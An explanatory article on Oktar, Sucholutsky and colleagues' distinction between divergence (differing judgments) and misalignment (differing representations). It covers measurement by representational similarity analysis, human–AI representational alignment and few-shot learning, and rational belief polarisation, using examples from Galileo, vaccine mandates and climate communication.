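# Ilia Sucholutsky and co-authors on the dimensions of disagreement between people and AI systems

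## What are the two dimensions of disagreement, and how do they come apart?

Disagreement usually means that two people judge the same thing differently, as when one believes that vaccines are safe and the other does not. Researchers in psychology, political science and philosophy have mostly used this definition, and they measure a disagreement by the distance between the two answers. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2024), a theoretical paper by Kerem Oktar, Ilia Sucholutsky, Tania Lombrozo and Thomas Griffiths, adds a second way to disagree. Two parties can also differ in how they represent the thing they are judging, which means the internal structure that produces their answers, such as their beliefs about what causes what. The paper calls a difference in judgments *divergence* and a difference in representations *misalignment*, and applies both terms to any agent that forms judgments,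 whether a person or an AI system.

In the paper, two agents are misaligned when their representations are dissimilar, even if neither is dangerous or wrong. This differs from the usual sense in AI safety, where a misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not want.

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) dated the first public draft of *Dimensions of Disagreement* 2 October 2023, about ten weeks after the journal *Decision* had received a manuscript. *Decision* accepted a revised version in May 2024 and published it online that August. In the draft, the authors call the two dimensions "correlated, but distinct" and hold that neither is necessary or sufficient for the other. They qualified this position in the journal version, adding a section on how the dimensions relate, a figure about vaccine mandates and a long footnote on the limits of measurement.

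Oktar, a psychologist at Princeton University, led the work. The author note lists Sucholutsky in a supporting role on the concept, the figures and the writing, while Lombrozo and Griffiths helped with the figures and revision. Sucholutsky was then a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at Princeton, with a doctorate in statistics from the University of Waterloo. His CV lists a move to New York University in September 2024 and a planned move to Purdue University in August 2026, and Purdue University's *11 New faculty members join Purdue CS* (2026) confirms that he has taken up the Purdue post. Much of his research concerns representational alignment, the degree to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The second dimension of disagreement is in effect a lack of this alignment.

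### Galileo and the pope

The authors introduce both terms through the trial of Galileo, who held that the sun is at the centre of the universe, against Pope Urban VIII, who held that the Earth is. Suppose that each man has a credence in the claim "the sun is at the centre", that is, a probability he assigns to it. The divergence between them is the gap between the two credences. If Galileo is nearly certain that the claim is true and Urban nearly certain that it is false, the gap is close to 1, the largest it can be. (Both versions of the paper date the conviction to 1663. That must be a slip: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei* (2005), the Inquisition condemned Galileo on 22 June 1633, and he died in 1642.)

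The same two men could also be asked whether there will be a solar eclipse on a given date. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models gave very similar answers to such questions, so someone who knew only the two men's forecasts would find almost no divergence and conclude that they agreed about the solar system. That person would miss the misalignment between them, which is that one man pictures an Earth that travels around the sun and the other pictures an Earth that stands still while everything else moves.

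The paper cites Gearhart (1985), *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*, but this is only indirect evidence of how similar the forecasts were, because its subject is how accurate Copernicus's circular orbits could have been made. Gingerich (1975) gives more direct evidence in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*. He recomputed where the planets had been in the sixteenth century and found that errors in the published tables were about as large after Copernicus as before, reaching roughly five degrees for Mars in both cases.

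But errors of the same size can point in opposite directions. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the astronomer Tycho Brahe's comparisons of his own observations with the forecasts of both systems. On 10 August 1593, the earth-centred forecast put Mars more than five degrees ahead of where Tycho saw it, and the sun-centred forecast put it more than four degrees behind. That is a gap of over nine degrees, about eighteen times the width of the full moon. For the sun and the moon, the two forecasts stayed within a degree of each other in all of his comparisons. The claim of near-identical predictions is therefore fair for eclipses, the example Sucholutsky and co-authors use, but overstated for Mars. The example still works in principle, because moving the centre of a set of orbits from the Earth to the sun does not by itself change the direction in which a planet is seen. The disagreement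 over Mars came more from the details of the tables than from the choice of centre.

Galileo's credence is also less certain than the example requires. Kelly (2026) argues in *Galileo's Three Repudiations of Copernicanism* that Galileo never publicly asserted the truth of the sun-centred system, though everyone assumed that he believed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he told Kepler privately in 1597 that he believed it and openly supported it in print in 1613. The definition is unaffected because it concerns what a person believes, but public statements can be an unreliable basis for calculating divergence, particularly when the speaker is under the Inquisition's scrutiny.

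Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who admonished Galileo in 1616, may be a better counterpart to Galileo in the example than the pope. According to the encyclopedia, Bellarmine thought that planetary models could predict positions but could not reveal the physical structure of the heavens. Galileo thought that the models described something real. Two people with these views could accept every number in a table of planetary positions and still disagree about whether the table was only a tool for prediction or also described the physical heavens.

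### Four pairs of people and a vaccine mandate

The journal version includes a modern example in which the disputed claim is that vaccines should be mandatory. A credence of 0.8 represents belief in the claim, and 0.2 represents disbelief. A hypothetical researcher measures only one part of each person's representation, which is whether they think science or corporate profit drives vaccine research. Four kinds of pairs of people are then possible.

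| | Aligned on what drives vaccine research | Misaligned on what drives vaccine research |
|---|---|---|
| **Convergent** (same credence) | Both credit science, and both favour a mandate | One credits science and the other profit, but each trusts the institutions involved, and both favour a mandate |
| **Divergent** (0.8 and 0.2) | Both credit science, but only one of them trusts scientific institutions | One credits science and favours a mandate; the other sees profit at work and opposes it |

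In the pair who are aligned and yet diverge, both people say that scientific research produces vaccines. The first also thinks that academic research is reliable, infers that vaccines are safe and effective, and ends up at 0.8. The second thinks academic research is unreliable, so the same starting point gives no support to a mandate, and ends up at 0.2. The researcher asked what drives vaccine research but did not ask about trust, so the two appear identical even though their representations differ in a part that nobody measured. Oktar and colleagues think that this happens all the time in everyday conflicts, where people know that they disagree but are mistaken about why.

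In the opposite pair, two people are misaligned, but trust leads them to the same conclusion. One believes that companies develop vaccines for money but trusts them to make good products. The other believes in disinterested science. Both want the mandate. Their agreement may be fragile, because a fraud scandal at a drug company would give the first person a reason to oppose the mandate but might not change the second person's mind. Sucholutsky and his co-authors also worry about this combination in AI systems whose training rewards them for matching human judgments.

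The numbers in the figure are invented for illustration. The authors did not survey anyone, so the 0.8 and 0.2 don't measure how common each kind of pair is.

### Where values belong

Sucholutsky and co-authors treat a difference in values as a difference in representation, rather than as a third dimension of disagreement. They count moral commitments as part of a person's representation of the topic, along with causal beliefs about how companies or scientists develop vaccines and intuitions about how dangerous diseases are. Many people who oppose vaccine mandates accept the same facts as their opponents but give more weight to bodily autonomy, which would ordinarily be called a disagreement about values. Under the paper's definitions, two people who differ only in how much they value autonomy are misaligned, and if they also reach different verdicts on the mandate, they diverge as well.

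Using a single category for whatever lies behind a judgment has some merit. Facts and values are hard to separate in real disputes, and this scheme doesn't require researchers to separate them first. It also extends naturally to moral questions, where the judgment itself is about what ought to happen. And what a person values depends in part on what that person can conceive of. Sucholutsky and his co-authors make this last point in passing. He also co-wrote a paper with that thesis in its title, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2024), where value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values.

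The drawback is that "misaligned" now covers two quite different situations. If one person thinks that profit drives vaccine research and another thinks that science does, at least one of them has an incomplete picture, and evidence could in principle show which. If one person cares more about autonomy than another, it is much less clear that either is wrong, or that any evidence would bring them to agree. Someone told only that two people are misaligned does not know which situation they are in, and would need to know before trying to help. The thesis that shared concepts are a prerequisite for shared values also supports distinguishing the two, because it treats values as something beyond concepts.

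Sucholutsky and co-authors partly draw this distinction elsewhere in the paper. They suggest that people may call a question subjective, as with morality or love, when representations of it vary widely and there is no basis for deciding which is more accurate or useful. This criterion is close to how many people would separate values from facts. But they offer it as a possible explanation of how people think about subjectivity, not as part of their definition of misalignment. For a dispute such as the one over mandates, it would probably be sensible to record separately which components of a misalignment are values.

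### Which causes which

Sucholutsky and co-authors hold that, at the moment of judgment, misalignment causes divergence and not the reverse. A person's answer comes from that person's representation, so when two people give different answers, a difference between their representations explains it.

Over time, divergence can also produce misalignment. Sucholutsky and co-authors imagine a Republican and a Democrat debating vaccine mandates. Midway through, the Republican notices that their judgments have diverged, and later infers from this, "I must value bodily autonomy." The idea draws on research on rationalisation, in which people infer their preferences from their own judgments. The new self-understanding then shapes the next judgment, so a divergence on one question can lead to misalignment on many.

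This is a loop only if the Republican's inference creates or strengthens the commitment to autonomy, because only then does divergence cause misalignment. If the commitment was there all along and the debate only revealed it, the Republican's self-knowledge has improved, but the representation behind the original judgment is unchanged, and all the causation still runs from misalignment to divergence. Sucholutsky and co-authors allow for both possibilities, writing that people may use divergence to "update or create" representations. Their example is hypothetical, and they offer no data that would distinguish the two.

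The one-way claim also needs a qualification, because agents may process the same representations differently when they reach a judgment. Two people might hold the same beliefs about a vaccine's rare side effects, but one might weigh the small probability carefully while the other rounds it down to zero. They would diverge because of a difference in reasoning, which is neither of the paper's two dimensions. Oktar and colleagues mention this possibility briefly, saying that divergence despite alignment can come from unmeasured components "or their processing".

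### A difference of kind or of coverage

The trust example raises a doubt about the whole scheme. If the aligned pair diverged only because the researcher forgot to ask about trust, perhaps the two dimensions differ only because the questionnaire was incomplete. Sucholutsky and his co-authors address this doubt in a footnote by considering two extremes.

At one extreme, the researcher measures everything relevant to the judgment that a person could express. Two people who are aligned in this sense and reason alike must converge, because nothing else could make their answers differ. Misaligned people can still converge, as the astronomers did. At the other extreme, the researcher measures a single component. If that component is the judgment itself, misalignment and divergence are the same quantity.

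Better measurement therefore affects the two mixed pairs differently. Aligned people who diverge become rarer as the questionnaire covers more. Once it includes trust, the researcher reclassifies the pair in the example as misaligned, and at full coverage the only aligned pairs who still diverge are those who reason differently. So the draft's claim that divergence does not require misalignment holds for ordinary, partial measurement, but at full coverage it holds only for agents who reason differently, an exception that may matter a good deal when one of the agents is a machine. Misaligned people who converge do not disappear, because many different representations can lead to the same answer, and a longer questionnaire will only reveal more of them. This seems a good reason to think the distinction is one of kind.

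A sceptic could reply that the "representation" in the vaccine figure is itself a belief about what drives research, so a researcher could ask people how confident they are in it and calculate the divergence. In the Galileo case, too, the authors treat "the sun is at the centre" as the judgment in dispute when they define divergence, but as part of the background picture when they turn to eclipses. A representation also includes the connections between beliefs, such as whether a person's confidence in vaccines depends on confidence in scientists. The sceptic can turn these into judgments as well, by asking what the person would think of vaccines if scientists proved dishonest. This method would miss only what people cannot express, such as whether red looks the same to two observers, and the authors set that question aside.

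The distinction between roles still holds after the reply. Whether a belief counts as a judgment or as part of a representation depends on which claim is in dispute. Once the claim is fixed, the answer is different from the structure that produced it, and people can share the answer without sharing the structure. "They diverge on mandates" is complete as it stands, but "they are aligned on mandates" means little without a list of the components measured.

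## How are divergence and misalignment measured?

Divergence is the easier of the two to measure, because it takes only one answer from each agent. Oktar and colleagues write the gap between Galileo's credence and Pope Urban's as follows:

divergence = |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|

S is the claim that the sun is at the centre of the universe, and G and U stand for the two men. The vertical bars remove the sign, so it doesn't matter which man believes the claim. The same idea works for judgments that are not probabilities. For example, Minson and colleagues, whom Oktar and his co-authors cite, took the difference between two people's estimates of quantities such as the average income of Israeli families.

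### Does the gap match what people call disagreement?

Measuring disagreement by this gap assumes that the gap matches how much people think they disagree, which could be wrong. Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo tested that assumption with 238 adults in the United States in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs* (forthcoming in *Cognition*).

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to science, religion, politics or morality, and asked how true three statements from that domain were, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each statement, the participant then saw four characters, 12 in all, whose beliefs appeared on the same scale. One belief came from each quarter of the scale, so every participant saw some characters close to their own view and some far from it. The participant rated how much they disagreed with each character, again from 0 to 100.

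The researchers fitted five statistical models to these ratings, using four properties of the beliefs. Binary divergence is whether the two beliefs fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. Continuous divergence is the size of the gap between them. Extremity is the distance of the participant's own belief from the midpoint, and direction is whether the character's belief is on the same side of the midpoint as the participant's and at least as extreme.

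They scored the models by expected log predictive density (ELPD), the sum of the estimated log probabilities a model would give each rating after learning from all the others. A higher score means better predictions, and memorising the data is not enough to raise it.

| Model | Properties used | ELPD below the best model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rich belief | Both kinds of divergence, extremity, direction | Best model |
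| Extremity | Both kinds of divergence, extremity | 13.8 ± 10.8 |
| Continuous divergence | Both kinds of divergence | 160.8 ± 37.6 |
| Direction | Both kinds of divergence, direction | 165.2 ± 37.5 |
| Binary divergence | Opposite sides or not | 755.6 ± 85.5 |

These totals cover 2,856 ratings, so a gap of 160.8 is about 0.056 per rating. On average, the best model assigned about 6 per cent more probability to the ratings people chose than continuous divergence did, and about 30 per cent more than binary divergence did. The plain difference between credences is therefore a fair approximation, but it leaves something out, mainly extremity. For the same difference in credence, how much disagreement participants reported depended on how strong their own view was.

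The researchers tested whether the effect of extremity could arise because people read the scale unevenly, so that the step from 75 to 100 feels bigger than the step from 50 to 75. A version of continuous divergence that stretches the ends of the scale in this way scored 260.9 below the extremity model. *Are Disagreements Just Differences in Beliefs?*, an earlier conference paper from the same project, also found effects of extremity and direction in two experiments with 60 people each.

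So divergence alone doesn't explain what people call disagreement. The experiment doesn't show that misalignment explains the rest, because participants learned only one number about each character and nobody measured how anyone represented the issue. Oktar and colleagues offer misalignment as one of several possible explanations, which the experiment can't tell apart. Someone with a strong view on vaccination may expect a moderate to differ on autonomy and public health too, and may be reacting to that wider difference. They also suggest that strong views may be a sign of group membership, or a sign that a question has an objectively right answer.

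### From similarity ratings to a misalignment score

Researchers can learn little about a representation from a single answer, so they collect many answers and look at the pattern. In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe a general method of inferring the shape of each agent's hidden representation, choosing a measure of alignment, and applying it across several domains.

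1. Choose a set of items and find out how similar each agent takes every pair to be. A researcher can ask a person or a language model for a rating. With a neural network whose insides are accessible, the researcher can instead record the network's internal activity for each item, as a list of numbers, and calculate how close the lists are.
2. Put each agent's ratings in a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per item. Each pair counts once, so n items give n(n − 1)/2 ratings.
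3. Correlate the two agents' ratings across the pairs. A correlation of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly, and lower values mean more misalignment.

This is called representational similarity analysis. Its main advantage is that it works even when the two agents' internal codes are completely different. Oktar and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Sarah and Casey, who see individual colours differently, so what looks red to one may look green to the other. But if both find red closer to purple than to green, and agree similarly about the other pairs, their matrices match and they can talk about colours without trouble. In the illustration they differ slightly over purple, and that is the only difference between their matrices.

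In this invented example, three people, A, B and C, rate the similarity of each of the six possible pairs of four animals from 0 to 1.

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and mouse | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bat and swallow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bat and lizard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mouse and swallow | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mouse and lizard | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Swallow and lizard | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

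A and B group the two mammals together, while C groups the two flying animals together. A's column correlates with B's at about 0.95 and with C's at about −0.51, so A is closely aligned with B and badly misaligned with C.

Now suppose the town is considering whether to protect the bats in its church tower. A and C each have a credence of 0.9 that it should, and B has a credence of 0.2. A and B diverge by 0.7 even though they are aligned, and A and C don't diverge at all even though they are misaligned, so neither divergence nor misalignment can be calculated from the other.

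### The choice of measure

Correlating similarity ratings is one of many methods. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common framework for cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, which had been developing such methods separately. The final version, whose authors include Oktar and Griffiths, appeared in October 2025. The framework divides a typical study into five components: the data, the two systems, the measurements of each system, the representations inferred from those measurements (called embeddings), and the function that turns a pair of representations into an alignment score. In the bat example, these are the four animals, two of the people, their ratings, their matrices and the correlation.

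The systems being compared can be very different, as one of their examples shows. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures to monkeys and people, recording from single brain cells in the monkeys and scanning the people's brains. Nobody can directly compare a cell's firing with a scanner's signal, but each kind of recording yields a table of how different the responses to any two pictures are, and the two tables were similar.

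According to the framework, such studies have three aims: measuring alignment, bridging representations, and increasing alignment. Measuring alignment matters most for disagreement. Bridging means mapping two representations into a shared space, as Hebart and colleagues did when they used 1.46 million human choices of the odd one out to find 49 dimensions along which people compare objects. Increasing alignment means changing at least one system so that it becomes more like the other. In a passage on differences between individuals, Sucholutsky and colleagues note that people differ even in how they represent animals. There they cite the disagreement paper for the view that strategies for resolving conflict must deal with both diverging opinions and the alignment of representations, but they do not test that view.

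Sucholutsky and co-authors acknowledge that the score depends on the measure. Suppose one network devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to signal A and 1 per cent to signal B, and another does the reverse. A regression that predicts one network's activity from the other's would rate them identical, because both contain the same information. Representational similarity analysis would rate them very dissimilar, because most of their activity represents different signals. Neither result is a mistake. Sucholutsky and co-authors recommend using several measures and checking whether the conclusion holds across them.

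The choice of dataset also affects the result. In one language model, neurons that appeared to encode song titles when researchers used one dataset appeared to encode the dates of historical events when they used another. Noise also limits how high a score researchers can expect. If A rated the animals again next week and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95, B's ratings would match A's as closely as A's two sets match each other, and there would be no misalignment left to explain. A correlation in a study of disagreement is hard to interpret without this kind of ceiling.

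### What a similarity matrix can miss

A more basic problem is that the disagreement paper's formal measure compares patterns of similarity, but its examples mostly involve causal beliefs, trust and values. A similarity matrix can easily miss all three.

Similarity ratings normally don't capture the direction of causal beliefs. One person may think that the pursuit of profit drives vaccine research, and another that successful research brings in the profit, yet both could rate "profit" and "vaccine research" as closely related. Ratings can also miss differences in trust. Someone who relies on scientists for the truth about vaccines and someone who thinks scientists are covering it up might both connect scientists strongly with vaccine safety. Two people could also agree that a vaccine mandate is much like a seat-belt law but differ greatly in how much they mind being told what to do. In the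 bat example, A's and B's ratings don't show why B opposes protecting the bats. The reason could be a fear of disease.

A researcher could partly fix this by adding items. If the set included "reliable witness" and "con man", the ratings would probably reflect a person's trust in scientists. But the researcher would have to know beforehand that trust was the issue, which the measurement was supposed to reveal.

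Similarity ratings work better for the astronomical example. The earth-centred system groups the sun with Mars, as bodies that travel around the Earth, while the sun-centred system groups the Earth with Mars. Ratings of how similar the Earth, the sun and Mars are would probably separate Galileo from the pope quite well. Similarity seems to work when people disagree about what kind of thing something is, and less well when they disagree about what causes what or how much something matters.

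The definition of misalignment is broader than the usual way of measuring it, so none of this refutes the definition. The vaccine figure of Oktar and colleagues, for instance, compares stated causal beliefs without using a similarity matrix. The framework also allows measurements to be graphs, so a researcher could draw each person's causal beliefs as arrows between events and count the arrows that differ. The closest work that the disagreement paper describes is by Brandt (2022), who estimated how strongly people associate pairs of political concepts, such as gay rights and gun ownership, and compared the patterns across people. These associations are much closer to a real dispute than colours are, but they don't show which of two things a person thinks causes the other.

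A high correlation between two people's matrices is weak evidence that they understand a dispute in the same way. The paper borrows mature, efficient methods from AI research, but these methods measure something narrower than what it argues people should attend to.

### Does alignment with people improve AI systems?

Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned behaviour. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and produce the same result, and two systems with similar representations at an early stage can process them differently later. They still think representations are worth studying as a tool for aligning behaviour, because a system's initial representations constrain what it will learn to do.

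The best-known result on the question comes from an older paper, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023). Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted a U-shaped relation between a model's alignment with people and how well it learns a new category from a handful of examples (few-shot learning). Very aligned and very misaligned models should both do well, and those in between should do badly.

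The argument treats learning as a conversation. A teacher sees a new object and tells the student, one comparison at a time, that it is closer to this known object than to that one. Let ε be the probability that a comparison comes out the other way in the student's representation. Each comparison then carries this much information, in bits:

C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The student gets a full bit from each message when ε is 0, and also when ε is 1, because a student who knows that every message is reversed can reverse it back. At ε = 0.5, the messages carry no information. The four animals allow 12 comparisons. A and B agree on 10 of them, so A's messages to B would carry about 0.35 bits each. A and C agree on only four, so A's messages to C would carry about 0.08 bits each.

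To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 computer-vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They measured alignment in three ways and had the models learn 100 image categories from 1 to 80 examples of each. The most aligned models learned best, and the least aligned tended to beat those in the middle. Accuracy on unusual depictions of familiar objects, such as paintings and toys, followed the same pattern. By one of the measures, the five most aligned models averaged 61.6 per cent, the five nearest the mean 39.2 per cent and the five least aligned 51.3 per cent. Alignment accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure alignment.

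The high end of the U is more convincing than the low end. In the theory, the worst point is where teacher and student agree on half the comparisons. In the test, it is the average alignment of the 491 models, and there is no reason the two should coincide. The theory also predicts that low alignment helps a model only if it disagrees with people more often than chance and the learner can exploit the reversal. A vision model whose judgments are simply unrelated to people's would be near the worst point. The researchers report that every model in one family, BEiT, combined very low alignment with good few-shot learning, so the low end may partly reflect the strengths of particular designs.

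More recent experiments support the high end of the U. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned vision models to match human similarity judgments. Accuracy after a single example per category rose in 32 of 40 cases, and accuracy on photographs that usually fool such models rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Because each model was compared with its own original version, this is stronger evidence than a correlation across models. But it does not retest the U. One model's agreement with people on broad distinctions rose from 36 per cent, where guessing would give 33, to 66, and improvement over that range fits a straight line as well as a U. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) confirmed that nine models fine-tuned in this way match human choices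 better than their originals (57.9 against 48.0 per cent), but did not test how well they learn.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that larger language models are more aligned with people. Larger models are also usually more capable, so size alone could explain a correlation between alignment and ability.

Two further studies compare models only with other models, not people, but they suggest when alignment should help. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) found that language models more aligned with a vision model performed better when text and images carried mostly the same information. As the share of information found in only one of the two grew, the advantage disappeared, and at one point the less aligned models did better. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026),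 alignment between language and vision models correlated at 0.73 with scores on a test of science questions but had no significant correlation with scores on mathematical word problems. This fits a caveat in the 2023 paper, where Sucholutsky and Griffiths expected human-like representations to be of little use in areas such as protein folding, where human intuitions are poor. The U-shape is still a finding from one set of vision models, though Sucholutsky's lab presents it as representative work on its page *Alignment between human and AI minds*.

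Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that making AI systems more human-like could also make AI-generated material harder to detect, and that developers have to choose which humans to align a system with, perhaps without noticing the choice. The second risk is especially relevant to disagreement because the 2023 study, like much of this work, pooled many people's judgments. In the bat example, the average of A's and C's ratings correlates at only about 0.49 with each of them, so a model that matched the average perfectly would be moderately misaligned with both.

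## Why can more shared evidence fail to settle a disagreement?

Oktar and colleagues argue that people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, and that this response, known as belief polarisation, can be both common and rational when people represent the evidence differently. This conflicts with what researchers who study science communication call the deficit model, the idea that people disagree because some of them lack information, so giving everyone the same information should bring them together. That idea seemed so natural that in 1982 the psychologists Lee Ross and Craig Anderson thought people who polarised in this way were defying "any normative strategy imaginable".

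### Two listeners and one source

Suppose that Maya and Tom are both undecided about a claim, H, so each has a credence of 0.5 in it. A source then asserts that H is true. Maya thinks the source would say this with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.2 if it were false. Tom thinks the source tends to get things backwards, so his probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives:

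odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if H is true) / P(statement if H is false)

Maya and Tom both start with odds of 1 to 1. After the first statement, Maya multiplies her odds by 4 and Tom divides his by 4. After a second, independent statement, they each do the same again.

| | Before | After one statement | After two statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's credence in H | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
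| Tom's credence in H | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Divergence | 0 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Tom's credence, if he shared Maya's view of the source | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

Neither has reasoned badly. They agreed on H at first, and the shared evidence made them diverge. Oktar and colleagues describe the same situation without numbers, using a source who argues that people are warming the climate.

If Tom adopts Maya's view of the source after hearing the two statements, he has to reinterpret them. If he keeps his credence of 0.06 and applies the new view only to later statements, two more will raise it to just 0.5.

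If Tom merely distrusted the source, thinking it would say the same thing whether or not H was true, the ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 0.5. To polarise, moving away from H, he has to think the statement is more likely if H is false, which is a much stronger belief. Stubbornness is therefore probably much more common than polarisation.

### From chess to climate change

Oktar and colleagues take much of this argument from earlier work. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) describe two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite.

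Jern and colleagues consider it obvious that people can draw opposite conclusions if they disagree about what the evidence indicates, as Maya and Tom do. They ask whether polarisation can be rational even when people agree on how likely the evidence would be in every possible situation. If the evidence depends only on H, it can't be, because everyone's belief in H must then move in the same direction. Rational polarisation becomes possible when another factor also affects the evidence and people start with different beliefs about that factor.

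Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Suppose that studies are usually right when the expert consensus is right, but right only half the time when the consensus is wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Alice has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime, and she thinks most experts disagree. Conflicting studies are more likely if the experts are wrong, so her credence rises to about 0.88. Bob has a credence of 0.2 and thinks most experts believe the death penalty does deter crime, so the same studies lower his credence to about 0.12. Jern and colleagues claim only that this could explain the result, since nobody knows what the participants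 assumed.

To control people's assumptions, Jern and colleagues gave 417 participants an invented medical case. Participants saw how common each of four diseases was, judged which of two classes the patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. Depending on the results, a perfect Bayesian would become more certain, less certain or neither. In the condition where a perfect Bayesian would become more certain, 43 per cent of participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate did so, compared with 22 per cent in the control group. Participants who weren't asked that extra question most often became less certain in the same condition. Jern and colleagues call these results "qualified support".

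In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people and found the same pattern. When they should have become more certain, 44.8 per cent did, compared with 30.5 per cent of the control group. But the average change in certainty was no larger than in the control group. A second experiment with 1,206 people gave similar results, even when one answer would have meant higher taxes for the participant. The best-fitting model represented only two hypotheses at a time. People in these experiments polarised less than an ideal reasoner would have, so the mathematics may overstate how often shared evidence polarises people.

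*Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Cook, 2016) reports an experiment that Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky ran in 2013 on a real dispute. They told some of their 325 American and 400 Australian participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In Australia, the message partly offset the influence of political outlook, and supporters of free markets moved further towards accepting human-caused warming than opponents did. In the United States, it raised estimates of the consensus overall, but strong supporters of unregulated markets became less convinced of both the consensus and human-caused warming.

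Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a model in which political outlook affects trust in climate scientists, and trust affects how people interpret a consensus. Using this model, they attributed the American backlash to active distrust among a small number of conservatives. Someone who thinks scientists are conspiring would expect them to agree even if the claim were false, so their agreement is no reason to believe it. This is close to Tom's position, but the evidence for it is fragile. When Cook, Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker later tested the message on a larger American sample, they did not find the backlash, and Gelpí and colleagues note that correcting misinformation doesn't usually backfire. For most people in these studies, the deficit model worked reasonably well.

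This argument also can't explain how polarisation could be rational when people can predict which way their own beliefs will move. According to Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, standard Bayesian assumptions imply that such polarisation is irrational, whatever people's background beliefs. Before the source speaks, Maya thinks it equally likely to assert H, which would take her to 0.8, or to deny it, which would take her to 0.2, so the average is 0.5, where she already is. She and Tom can foresee that they will end up 0.6 apart, but neither can foresee which way they will move. Someone who joins a political group knowing that it will make them more left-wing can foresee the direction. Dorst thinks that this can be rational too, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to show it.

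### Evidence that separates two pictures

Shared evidence can also fail to settle a disagreement when it fits both sides' representations equally well. For example, stars look the same size all year. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre expected this, because a stationary Earth stays at the same distance from the stars. Those who put the sun at the centre expected it too, because they thought the stars were so far away that the Earth's movement made no visible difference. In their draft, Oktar and colleagues wrote that this observation led scholars to "polarized conclusions", but in the journal version they called the result entrenchment. The later wording is better, because when both theories make an observation equally likely, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem is 1 and neither side has a reason to change its view.

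Observations of Venus were more useful. In Ptolemy's earth-centred system, Venus stays roughly between the Earth and the sun, so its sunlit side mostly faces away from us and it should never look nearly full. If Venus circles the sun, it should go through a full set of phases like the moon's, which Galileo began to see through his telescope in 1610. But the phases didn't settle everything, because they also fit Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth. People can use evidence to choose only among the representations that someone has thought to compare.

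Oktar and colleagues conclude that people trying to resolve a dispute should look for evidence on which their representations make different predictions. If a family member opposes vaccines because he thinks science is corrupt, more studies of vaccine safety may not help, but evidence that science is fairly unbiased might.

Tom's case shows why this could work. Suppose he is now 90 per cent sure that the source gets things backwards and gives the other 10 per cent to Maya's view that it is reliable. Hearing the source repeat H will not change those figures, because it could be a reliable source repeating a truth or a backward one repeating a falsehood. But if the source makes three statements that Tom can check, and all three are right, he should raise his confidence in Maya's view to about 88 per cent. The two original statements about H would then bring his confidence in H to about 83 per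 cent.

It matters that Tom can check the statements himself. A person who thinks scientists are corrupt has grounds to dismiss a study showing that they are honest, because scientists produced it. It may also be hard to know which evidence to look for. Oktar and colleagues point to a method that generates images of faces to separate two representations as sharply as possible, and they suggest extending such methods to more complex concepts. They did not test whether evidence chosen in this way settles arguments between people.

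### Differences that people don't notice

None of this advice helps people who don't realise they are misaligned. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied how often that happens with ordinary words. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each participant answered the same 36 questions twice, all about one animal or one politician, and guessed how many people in 100 would give the same answer.

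When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so the differences between them were not just carelessness. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a method that adds a group only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. They also used a formula from ecology, which estimates how many species a survey has missed, to estimate that the whole population holds between 5 and 50 versions, depending on the word. They summarise this as at least ten to thirty versions. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

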